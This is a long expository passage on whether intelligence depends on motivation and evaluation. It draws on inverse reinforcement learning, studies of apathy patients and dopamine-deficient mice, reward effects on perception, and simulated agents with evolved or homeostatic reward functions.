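
An imitator can pick up values without ever receiving a reward. Consider an idealised expert who usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Researchers call such an expert soft-optimal, and describe the choices with this formula:

log p(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / t

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking it. V(s) is a version of the value of the situation, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number t measures how random the choices are. When t is close to 0, the expert almost always takes the best action. For any two actions a and b, V(s) cancels out:

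Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = t × ln(p(a|s) / p(b|s))

Suppose an expert chooses option a 80% of the time and option b 20% of the time, and t = 1. The gap in value between a and b is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A network trained only to predict this expert's choices would learn these probabilities, and anyone who knew t could calculate the gap from them. This makes Heylighen's remark about recipes precise. If writers choose their words partly by what they value, a model that predicts those words well has learned something about their values.

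An imitator can contain information about value without evaluating anything. It evaluates only if it uses something like Q to rank its own options, for example when it has to plan in a situation the expert never met. This is one reason to look inside language models for "value neurons", units whose activity tracks how well things are likely to go.

However, inferring values from behaviour has a serious limit. Because t is usually unknown, the same choices, such as 80% a and 20% b, fit several kinds of expert.

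| The expert | t | Value of a minus value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Favours better actions | 1 | 1.39 |
| Favours better actions, but more haphazardly | 2 | 2.77 |
| Favours worse actions | −1 | −1.39 |
| Acts from habit, whatever the value | Does not apply | Could be anything |

The 80% and 20% don't rule out the third expert, even though it sounds absurd. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that the problem remains even when the expert is known to be perfectly rational. Many different rewards make the same behaviour best, including a reward of 0 for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is worse when nobody knows how rational the expert is. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because explanations like the third and fourth can be as simple as the true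 one.

This doesn't contradict Bowling and colleagues' theorem that preferences meeting the five conditions determine everything about the reward except its scale. The theorem assumes a full set of preferences, including preferences between histories that will never happen, but an observer sees only the choices that someone actually makes.

The ambiguity is harmless while an imitator stays in familiar situations, where every explanation that fits the behaviour predicts the same choices, but it matters when the situation changes. A passenger who nearly always takes the window seat may like the view, or may dislike being climbed over. On a night flight there is no view, so only the second reason still applies, and we can't tell from her past choices which reason she had.

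Human text includes people's explanations of their choices as well as the choices themselves. These explanations are also behaviour, so to learn from them a reader has to assume that most people are fairly honest and know their own minds. People make that assumption about each other all the time, and it usually works. A network could learn how far to trust it from the same text, because people also write about liars and about people who deceive themselves.

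## Patients, animals and volunteers: what happens when motivation fails or varies

Theorists choose the preferences of the agents in their formal theories. Nobody can edit a person's preferences like this, but brain injuries sometimes take away much of a person's motivation and leave them able to talk and take tests. Neurologists call a severe loss of motivation apathy and distinguish it from depression because apathetic people often don't feel sad. If the use claim is true, apathetic people should have trouble using whatever intelligence they still have.

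### KD's strokes

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD. Strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. It is part of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help people select and start actions. KD recovered physically within days, but he remarked that his friends now thought him boring. He answered questions in a few words and never asked any. He lost his job and then didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving to a new flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered". Most days he sat at home until his flatmates came back and cooked. He knew he had changed and didn't seem to mind much. He wasn't depressed, and his verbal and performance IQ were in the normal range.

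So KD could still solve problems that a psychologist gave him. To find out how much rewards affected him, Adam and colleagues measured his eye movements in two tasks. In the traffic-light task, he watched a light change from red to amber to green and had to look at a target to one side when the light turned green. The sooner he looked after green, the more he won. A movement that began 50 milliseconds (ms) after green earned about 91 pence, and one that began after 250 ms earned about 12 pence. Looking before green cost him 10 pence. People need about 200 ms to start an eye movement, so anyone who waits for the green light earns little. To win more, they have to guess when the light will change and risk the fine.

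Healthy men of about KD's age made 42% of their eye movements early, meaning before the green light or too soon after it to be a reaction. KD made only 8% early. The healthy men also moved early more often as the session went on, while KD's rate hardly changed over 500 trials.

In the other, simpler task, a target appeared on the left or the right, and KD had to look at it as fast as he could. Only one side paid, and that side switched every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy people looked slightly faster towards the side that paid, but KD didn't.

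He then took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. After some months his doctors stopped it, and after four weeks without medication they started him on ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

| | Early eye movements | Time to look at the paying side | Time to look at the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 235 ms | 236 ms |
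| KD an hour after his first dose of levodopa | 14%, rising to 43% | 211 ms | 238 ms |
| KD after four weeks without drugs | Close to the level before treatment | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 183 ms | 208 ms |

On ropinirole, KD won 27.3 pence per trial in the traffic-light task, up from 14 before treatment. This was as much as the best healthy participant won. He also talked more freely, took more interest in what was going on around him, and found a job. The same dose of levodopa had no significant effect on healthy people.

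KD seems to have been indifferent to the money rather than afraid of the fine, because money also made no difference to him in the simpler task, which had no fines. Practice doesn't explain his improvement, because most of it disappeared when he stopped taking levodopa. For the same reason, the drug can't have worked only by helping him learn what paid. He seems to have needed the dopamine to act on what he had learned.

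KD's case supports a modest version of the use claim. He could solve problems before treatment, but outside the clinic he did little with that ability until the drugs made him respond to rewards. But Adam and colleagues report only that his IQ was normal, so he may have lost some ability too. They also used a placebo only with the healthy participants, so KD's expectations may have helped him find the job, though they seem less likely to explain why his eyes moved 27 ms faster towards one side of a screen.

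### Minds that stop without a prompt

Some patients with damage to the basal ganglia seem to stop thinking when nobody is talking to them. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition loss of psychic self-activation. People with it rarely move or speak unprompted. They lose interest in what used to motivate them, show little emotion, and report that their minds are empty. Outside stimulation temporarily reverses the condition.

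Their patient, LD, was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. After 15 days in a coma, he neither talked nor started any activity unless someone prompted him. He didn't complain, but when doctors asked, he agreed he was ill and said he felt a complete mental emptiness. He also said he had no feelings, though he thought he might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. His speech was so quiet and hurried that people could barely follow it, but he could raise his voice for a while when asked.

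LD is about as close as medicine comes to the Vulcan who has no preferences but answers any question, though his reasoning, unlike hers, was imperfect. Fifteen months after the overdose, he scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns, where the average is 100. But his verbal IQ was 79, and he could think of only 3 words beginning with a given letter in the time healthy people take to think of about 16. He also did badly on tests of executive functions (planning and switching between rules). In a memory test, he recalled 15 words without help, while healthy people recall about 39.

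Hints raised LD's total on the memory test substantially, to 40, against 46 for healthy people. In a card-sorting test, he could rarely name the rule behind a correct sort, but he had no trouble sorting the cards when the examiner told him the rule. This suggests that he had plenty of knowledge but didn't start searching for it.

His recovery counts against that explanation. Three years after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly, and told his doctors that he was dreaming again. But his unaided recall was no better than before, at 13 words, and he still struggled to plan anything complicated. If a lack of motivation had caused his poor memory, his memory should have improved when his motivation came back.

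Riveros and colleagues think that motivation and cognition depend on separate circuits, in the lower and upper parts of the basal ganglia respectively. They cite a patient with damage to the lower globus pallidus whose behaviour changed but who had intact executive functions. Another patient, with damage to the upper globus pallidus, had poor executive functions but no loss of self-activation. There are very few such cases, but together they suggest that someone can lose much of the motivation to think while keeping the ability to do it, as the use claim requires.

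The same pattern is harder to find in larger groups of patients. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on a disease that destroys dopamine-producing cells and often causes apathy. Most studies found that apathetic patients also had worse memory or executive functions, but a few found no connection. In one trial, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors reduced apathy more than a placebo did, which fits KD's response to ropinirole. But LD took up to 750 mg of levodopa a day without any benefit. Apathy probably has several causes, only some of which involve a shortage of dopamine.

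Batrancourt, Lecouturier and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, filmed people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the front of the brain in which apathy is almost universal. Fourteen patients and 14 healthy people each spent seven minutes in a comfortable waiting room stocked with their favourite drinks, snacks and magazines. The healthy participants explored the room first and then settled into an activity. The patients were mostly inactive and explored less systematically. They examined books or magazines 5 times in total, compared with 17 for the healthy group, but had a drink 10 times, compared with 3. The patients apparently still acted on thirst or habit, but seldom out of curiosity.

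This also matters for the acquisition claim, because people learn a lot by exploring, and someone who never opens the magazine won't find out what is in it. But the patients who explored least also tended to have the worst executive function, so apathy may not have been the main reason they explored so little.

### Knowing better and choosing worse

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who acted readily but made terrible decisions. The best known is Elliot, whom he describes in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a good job and a family before a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Afterwards, his intelligence was still above average, and he did well on tests of memory and moral reasoning. But he lost his job, went bankrupt after investing with a disreputable partner, and divorced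 twice. At work, he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He told Damasio about all this with calm detachment.

In the laboratory, Elliot could list plenty of sensible ways to deal with a social problem, but he then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Another patient with similar damage spent nearly half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment, considering the weather, his other engagements and much else. When Damasio suggested one of the dates, the patient accepted it at once.

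Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a tight stomach. On this theory, the ventromedial cortex links that reaction to the kind of choice that caused it. When the person later considers a similar choice, the reaction returns, or the brain simulates it, and marks the option as bad before any detailed reasoning begins. Without such markers, people have to work through every option by calculation, and they either take very long or choose almost at random. The hypothesis applies the relevance argument to the brain, since it holds that feelings rank the options.

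Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game in 1994, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to measure the problem. Players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card wins $100 in play money if it comes from deck A or B, and $50 if it comes from C or D. Some cards also carry losses. Ten cards from A or B win $1,000 but lose $1,250, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D win $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $250. Healthy people start with A and B and gradually move to C and D, but patients with ventromedial damage keep going back to A and B.

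In 1997, Bechara and colleagues reported that healthy players started to sweat slightly before taking a card from a bad deck, and that they began to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. These three could judge one option better than another without that judgment guiding their choices.

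In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the idea that healthy players rely on an unconscious signal. Bechara's team had asked players broad questions, such as what they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it would win or lose. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices. Their reports showed knowledge of the right strategy more reliably than their choices did. If players have this knowledge, the sweating could result from knowing that a deck is dangerous, and the game gives no reason to think that the sweating comes first.

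This is a strong objection to the 1997 interpretation, but it leaves the patients' results unexplained, since Maia and McClelland tested only healthy people. Damasio's side also replied that the hypothesis never required the signals to be unconscious. Maia and McClelland also discuss a more damaging possibility, that the patients just have trouble changing a preference. Decks A and B start with several large wins and no losses, so everyone learns to prefer them and later has to switch. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early. The patients then did as well as healthy people.

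This result makes the gambling task much weaker evidence for the use claim. Someone who can learn which decks are good when the early cards aren't misleading is clearly evaluating them. Haas points out that psychopaths also do badly on the task, and takes this as a sign that they have a problem with valuation and not just with empathy. But they too might do badly because they are slow to give up a preference. That explanation doesn't apply to Elliot's afternoon with the documents, since he had no earlier preference to give up. The episode fits Damasio's theory well, but it is an anecdote.

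### What the patients could still do

None of these people had lost evaluation entirely. KD mostly waited for the green light as the researchers had asked, and he ate what his flatmates cooked. The strokes had spared part of his globus pallidus, and a scan showed that his main dopamine pathway was intact. LD counted and checked things compulsively, even though he reported having no feelings. Someone whose present evaluations had failed could also still act on values learned long ago.

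Prompting is particularly hard to interpret. The question "What is seven times eight?" might give LD a goal as a driver gives a satellite navigator a destination. In that case, he uses his intelligence for someone else's aims, and the use claim is true of evaluation but false of evaluative desire. But the question might revive some weak desire of his own, such as a wish to be polite or to be left in peace. The case reports don't show which happens. It might help to give such patients a hard problem, leave the room, and see how long they keep working.

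A complete loss of evaluation would be even harder to study. When doctors first tried to test LD, four months after the overdose, he had so little initiative that they couldn't finish. Someone with none at all would presumably sit through an IQ test without answering, and the psychologist couldn't tell whether they had lost their intelligence or just weren't using it. The evidence about intelligence therefore comes from patients who still have enough motivation to take the tests.

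These patients also provide little evidence about the acquisition claim, because they grew up with working motivation. KD had forty years to learn language, arithmetic and how to look for a job before he stopped caring about any of them. Cases of brain damage in infancy would be more informative. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their general intelligence was roughly normal, but they behaved irresponsibly and, unlike Elliot, also reasoned poorly about moral and social questions. Perhaps they never learned what Elliot had learned before his tumour. Two cases are only very tentative evidence that early trouble with evaluation can impair learning in one area and leave most of the rest intact. Both people still had working basal ganglia, so they probably had plenty of ordinary wants.

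### Mice without dopamine

Researchers can go further with animals by removing a motivational signal during learning. Richard Palmiter's group bred mice whose dopamine neurons can't make dopamine. Palmiter (2008) describes these mice in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*. They hardly move or eat, and they starve by four weeks of age, even with tasty food beside them. A daily dose of levodopa keeps them alive by restoring normal activity and feeding for about ten hours, so researchers can test the same mouse with and without dopamine.

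These mice seem to lack the motivation to get food rather than the ability, but this is hard to test because a mouse that doesn't move can't show what it knows. Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, got round this problem with caffeine, which makes the mice active without giving them dopamine. They put the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On caffeine, the mice chose arms at random, though they ate all the food when they picked the right one. The researchers then restored the mice's dopamine with levodopa. On the first day of this treatment, the mice went mostly to the correct arm, so they must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine.

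The experiment separates liking a reward, learning about it and being motivated to get it, which usually go together. The mice without dopamine ate the food when they found it, which suggests that they liked it, and they learned where it was, but they didn't go and get it. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, calls the missing part a motivational "wanting". On the action account of desire, these mice had no desire for the food, but on the pleasure account they may have desired it.

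Wanting a reward and liking it can occur separately, which most researchers had not expected. Through the 1980s, the leading theory was that dopamine produced pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts how Berridge and his colleagues believed this too, until their experiments on food reward in rats changed their minds. Addiction also fits the old theory badly. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if repeated drug use made the dopamine system more sensitive, and dopamine were pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and need less of them, which isn't what happens. Similarly, mice with too much dopamine run to a sweet reward faster and with fewer pauses than ordinary mice, but their faces show no extra enjoyment when they taste sugar.

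The maze result is awkward for another well-supported theory, in which dopamine carries the prediction error from which animals learn. When monkeys receive an unexpected drop of juice, most of their dopamine neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkeys have learned that a signal predicts the juice, the burst comes at the signal instead. In temporal-difference learning, the prediction error moves in the same way, from the reward to the earliest signal that predicts it. If only dopamine carried this error, mice without dopamine shouldn't have learned where the food was.

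A later experiment showed that these mice can't learn everything. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (2006), Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues first gave the mice levodopa and taught them to press levers for food. They then changed the rules so that only the lever under a blinking light gave food. For twelve days, five mice trained under the new rules on levodopa and five on caffeine. The mice on levodopa learned to prefer the correct lever, and the mice on caffeine didn't. When all ten then received levodopa, the five that had been on caffeine started without a preference and learned it over several days. They learned somewhat faster than the others had, so they may have learned something while on caffeine, but far less than the complete knowledge that the mice in the maze had shown.

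Robinson and colleagues suggest that the mice on caffeine may have failed to learn because they reached the food too long after pressing the lever to connect the two. Mice on levodopa went straight to the food after pressing the right lever, usually within five seconds, while mice on caffeine wandered around the cage and came across it later, apparently by accident. If this is right, the mice on caffeine could learn, but without wanting the food they never had the experience they needed to learn from. The dose of caffeine may also have interfered with learning directly. The researchers also used a virus to restore dopamine in one region, the dorsal striatum, and the treated mice learned the task and worked as hard for food as normal mice.

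This is some of the best evidence for a version of the acquisition claim. An animal has to gather its own experience, and what it wants largely determines what experience it gets. A network in pretraining, by contrast, processes all the text it is given and can't stop partway.

The mice show that an animal can learn where a reward is without the state that normally makes it go there, but not that learning can happen without any evaluation at all. According to Palmiter, they still prefer sugar when they have no dopamine. Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2005), in *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice*, found that such mice came to prefer the place where they had received morphine. Something in these animals still marks sugar and morphine as good, and it may have helped them learn the maze. Learning which arm of the maze has food in it also requires much less than general intelligence.

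### When money changes what people see

Researchers can't safely take away healthy people's motivation, even briefly, but they can vary it a little by paying them. Haas's main example is binocular rivalry, in which people see two pictures alternate when each eye is shown a different one.

Wilbertz, van Slooten and Sterzer (2014), in *Reinforcement of perceptual inference*, tested whether money would change which picture people see. If asked directly, participants might have reported the picture that paid whether or not they saw it, so the researchers used an indirect measure. They showed a rotating pattern of red stripes to one eye and one of blue stripes to the other. Small blurred patches appeared on each pattern in turn, and participants pressed a key to report where each patch was. They could see a patch only if it was on the pattern they were conscious of at that moment, so the patches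 they detected showed which colour they were seeing.

The session had ten three-minute blocks. No money was at stake in the first three or the last three. In the middle four, participants heard a coin drop from time to time while they were seeing one of the colours. Each coin added 10 cents to the pay of the 37 people in the reward experiment, or took 10 cents from the pay of the 34 others in the punishment experiment.

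Compared with the first blocks, people saw the rewarded colour for longer stretches than the other colour, and the punished colour for shorter stretches. The punishment result is more revealing, because if money had simply made a colour more noticeable, people should have seen the punished colour for longer too, as happens with pictures that experimenters have paired with something frightening. Haas adds that a coin gives the participant the same amount of information whether it is a gain or a loss, so a theory on which the brain only predicts its input can't easily explain why gains and losses have opposite effects. An active inference theorist could reply that the brain also has preferences about what it will encounter, but that reintroduces evaluation.

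The effects were fairly small. In each experiment, the difference between the colours was less than half the typical variation between people. The reward effect was statistically significant on a one-sided test, but neither colour changed significantly by itself. In the punishment experiment, people saw the punished colour for about as long as before and the safe colour for longer. The difference was no longer detectable once the coins stopped.

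Participants probably weren't cheating. Most didn't realise that the colour changes happened in their own heads, and the effects remained when Wilbertz and colleagues excluded everyone who might have used a strategy, which left 15 people in each experiment. The researchers admit that money could still have influenced which patches people responded to rather than what they saw. A later study, *Learned value modulates the access to visual awareness during continuous flash suppression*, used a different method. The experimenters showed an image to one eye and hid it from consciousness by showing rapidly changing patterns to the other. They found that the image's association with money affected when it became visible.

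Haas makes a similar case about attention and memory. People attend to things that have brought rewards, even when something else stands out more. They are also better at remembering to do something later, such as passing on a message, if they will earn money for it. She reasons that if this kind of memory depends on valuation, people with a damaged reward system should be worse at it. Most studies of people with Parkinson's disease find this, and people with depression have similar difficulties.

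The prediction was reasonable to test, but its success is weaker evidence than it looks. Parkinson's disease often impairs executive functions as well as motivation, and remembering to pass on a message at the right moment takes planning. LD's memory stayed poor after his drive returned, so a patient can have poor memory and low motivation without one causing the other. The payment experiments avoid this problem because their participants are healthy. They show that rewards influence memory and perception, but not that either requires rewards. In the reward experiment, people saw red and blue alternate for the first nine minutes, before any money was at stake, with each colour lasting about six seconds. Haas could say that some other value determined which colour people saw during that time, but neither colour had an advantage that would need explaining.

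## Artificial agents given needs or evaluators

Programmers can give a simulated creature a component that scores its situation, then run the same world thousands of times with and without it. Studies of people allow much less control. Neurologists can't choose which part of a patient's motivation to damage, and the researchers who paid volunteers to look at coloured stripes could only add a small reward to everything those people already cared about.

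### Creatures that inherit an evaluator

Ackley and Littman ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt it and describe its design in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The creatures live on a grid with carnivores, plants to eat, and trees to hide in. Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the creature senses into a move, and the evaluation network turns the same information into a number for how good the situation is. Creatures inherit both networks, but only the action network changes during their lives. If the evaluation rises after a move, the program makes that move more likely in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely.

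The creatures receive no instruction that plants are good. A creature whose evaluator scores closeness to carnivores highly will learn to approach them and will probably die before it reproduces, so evaluators that favour food and safety should spread.

Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved outlived the others, and that learning alone worked better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman gave no measures of statistical uncertainty, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run. They also tested creatures controlled by short lists of if-then rules instead of networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the last creature died, counting a run as 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive at the end.

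| Population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learns and evolves | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Only learns | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Only evolves | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | Not tested |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than the neural creatures that evolved but didn't learn, probably because 2,000 steps give evolution little time. The learning-only result is odd because evolution hadn't shaped those creatures' evaluators, which were presumably as likely to favour hunger as food. Learning may still have helped because a run continued until the last creature died, so a few creatures with evaluators that happened to be good could prolong it.

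These comparisons are better evidence that learning is useful than that evaluation is. Every population that could learn had an evaluator, so the experiment didn't test creatures that learned without one.

Ackley and Littman also reported that, over more than three million steps, behaviour that creatures first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate. Creatures with good instincts then survived even if their evaluators were bad. These creatures resemble the imaginary program whose engineers delete its scoring machinery once it has learned. This fits the acquisition claim better than the use claim, though the evidence covers only skills as simple as walking towards a plant.

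### Whether learning always needs an evaluator

Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning must rest on an innate evaluator. For learning to improve an animal's behaviour, something has to judge which changes are improvements. If the animal learned how to judge them, something else must have guided that learning, and so on back to an evaluator that the animal didn't learn.

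They also thought that Ackley and Littman had made evaluation too easy by giving the evaluator the creature's health and energy as inputs, since these determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Their own agents lived in worlds with 16 states and received no such inputs. In one world, each state is a string of four binary digits, and each of the four actions flips one digit. A state is good if exactly two digits are 1 and bad if three or four are. Agents that learned did better than agents with only innate behaviour in some of these worlds, but not all. The successful evaluators were fairly accurate but systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved behaviour.

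*Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes a counterexample to the regress argument's assumption that whatever guides learning must judge how well the creature is doing. Simulated animals searched a grid for ten pieces of food. Each animal's network received the direction and distance of the nearest food, along with the move the animal was about to make. It produced a prediction of what the animal would sense after that move, as well as the next move. During each animal's life, the program adjusted the network only to reduce errors in these predictions. Animals that learned to predict also got better at finding food as they aged, and their populations evolved faster and further than populations that didn't learn.

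These animals learned something useful without an evaluator of their own. But evaluation still guided the process from outside, because the researchers ranked all 100 animals by how much they had eaten and let only the best 20 reproduce.

Other agents evolve signals that train their own networks. Such a signal can specify what the network should have done without scoring how good the outcome was. In *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019), agents that both evolved and taught themselves ate about 40 more pieces of food on average than agents that only evolved.

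### Which rewards evolution would favour

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that the best reward to give an animal often isn't one that measures exactly how well it survives and reproduces, even though evolution selects for this. They tried thousands of reward functions one by one, rather than simulating evolution, and recorded which made agents most successful over a lifetime of learning.

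In their first world, food is in one corner of a small grid and water is in another. An agent scores a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water earns nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
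| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents are hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It makes thirst slightly unpleasant, but only in the sense that thirst lowers the reward by 0.04. Every reward function that outperformed the best food-only one penalised thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank plenty but ate too seldom.

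With unlimited time, a reward for food alone would have been enough, because value would have spread backwards from eating to drinking. But an agent lives for only 75,000 steps, and an inborn dislike of thirst means it doesn't have to discover that water matters. It still has to learn where the water is, because the location changes from one lifetime to the next. The experiment shows that a well-chosen evaluator speeds up learning, but this is not enough to establish the acquisition claim.

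More recent simulations come closer to natural selection. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from it. Births and deaths depend on the agents' ages and energy, with no central ranking. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), the agents' reward functions also change while they learn. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful. Potapov and colleagues thought a general intelligence would need the ability to improve its values during its life, and this is a simple case of it.

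A programmer can also supply the reward directly. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that evolved rewards are always somewhat out of date when creatures evolve together, because what is best for each depends on what the others do. They therefore rewarded each agent for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including copies carried by relatives. They joke that this reward is "given by God", because nothing in nature could supply it. In two simple environments, these agents were better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm, so an outside standard evidently didn't make them less capable.

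### Reward as the relief of a need

Animals seem to get much of their reward from meeting needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this idea into a formula. The body has several internal quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, and each has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's drive measures how far it is from all of them together:

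D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and H stands for all the levels together. The numbers n and m determine how much large departures count compared with small ones. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Suppose temperature is the only quantity, its set point is 37°C, and n and m are both 1, so that the drive is the distance from 37. An animal at 35°C moves into the sun and warms by 1.5 degrees, then stays there and warms by another 1.5.

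First step: |37 − 35| − |37 − 36.5| = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

Second step: |37 − 36.5| − |37 − 38| = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

The same amount of warmth is a reward the first time and a punishment the second, because the second dose takes the animal past its set point. Other values of n and m fit animal behavior better. With n = 4 and m = 2, warming up by one degree gives a reward of 5 when the animal is three degrees too cold but only 3 when it is two degrees too cold, just as food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

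Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also stays as close as possible to its set points, provided that later rewards count for less. Without that condition, an animal could stray far from its set point and return with no loss of total reward. For example, moving 5 degrees away would give a reward of −5, and coming back would give +5. If rewards shrink by a tenth at each step, coming back one step later gives only +4.5, so the total is −0.5.

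The theory also explains why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to warm themselves at the signal, and their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day, they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent rewarded according to Keramati and Gutkin's formula learned the same response.

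But the evaluator can reward something that doesn't meet the need, or fail to reward something that does. Thirsty animals learn to press a key that delivers water to their mouths, but not one that puts the same water straight into their stomachs, though this relieves their thirst just as well. Animals also work for saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much good a food will do, and gives the reward before the body has digested anything. If so, the animal is acting on a forecast of its body's needs, and the forecast can be wrong. To explain overeating, they add a bonus for very tasty food, regardless of hunger.

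The formula doesn't require a living body. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) applies it to artificial agents, and a programmer could also use it with a battery whose ideal charge is 80%. An enactivist would object that the battery level is only a number with a label, like the "hunger" input of Froese and Ziemke's robot.

### A digit reader with something at stake

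Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neurologist behind the somatic marker hypothesis, tried to answer this objection. In 2019 they proposed building machines that regulate themselves through something like homeostasis. They thought such machines could have something like feelings to motivate and evaluate what they do, and that this might help them adapt to a changing world. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticize earlier "homeostatic" machines much as Froese and Ziemke did. Programmers made those machines keep arbitrary numbers within a range, but the numbers had no effect on how well the machines worked.

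Man and colleagues therefore built a network whose decisions affect its own ability to learn. Its task is to recognise handwritten digits. In their experiment, digits also act like stimulants and sedatives on its learning rate, the size of the change it makes after each example. The digits 5 to 9 raise it and the digits 0 to 4 lower it, in each case by a tenth of its starting value. The procedure works like this:

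1. The network looks at an image and guesses which digit it shows.
2. At regular intervals, such as every hundredth image, the program works out what the learning rate would be if the network "ingested" the digit it had just guessed.
3. The program simulates two versions of the network learning from up to a hundred recent images, one at the current learning rate and one at the changed rate. It measures how accurately each version classifies those images.
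4. If the changed rate gives better accuracy, the network ingests the digit and adopts that rate. Otherwise it rejects the digit and keeps the old rate.
5. The network learns from the current image at whichever rate the program has selected.

Man and colleagues made the world change by occasionally swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. Swapping 0 and 9, for example, made "nine" the right answer to a picture of a 0 and made the picture's effect stimulating instead of sedative. They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed fixed and one whose rate drifted randomly, running each 20 times.

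When the labels never changed, the fixed-rate network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse, and it stayed close behind up to about 10 label swaps per pass through the training images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every hundred images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance (10% for ten digits), while the homeostatic network kept improving. The results were similar with pictures of clothes.

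The homeostatic network did well because it raised its learning rate, which let it replace old labels quickly. It was worse at lowering it again. When Man and colleagues alternated periods of many swaps with calm ones, the learning rate rose sharply during the swaps and mostly stayed high afterwards, which may have made the network somewhat less accurate in the calm periods.

Man and colleagues describe the network as needy and vulnerable. In plainer terms, the program tries two learning rates and keeps the one that works better. Existing methods, the best known of which is Adam, already adjust the size of a network's learning steps automatically, but Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with any of them. They argue that Adam would be unsuitable because it relies on a running record of past errors, which goes out of date when the labels change. They may be right, but without the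 comparison it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from homeostasis and how much from simply having an adjustable learning rate.

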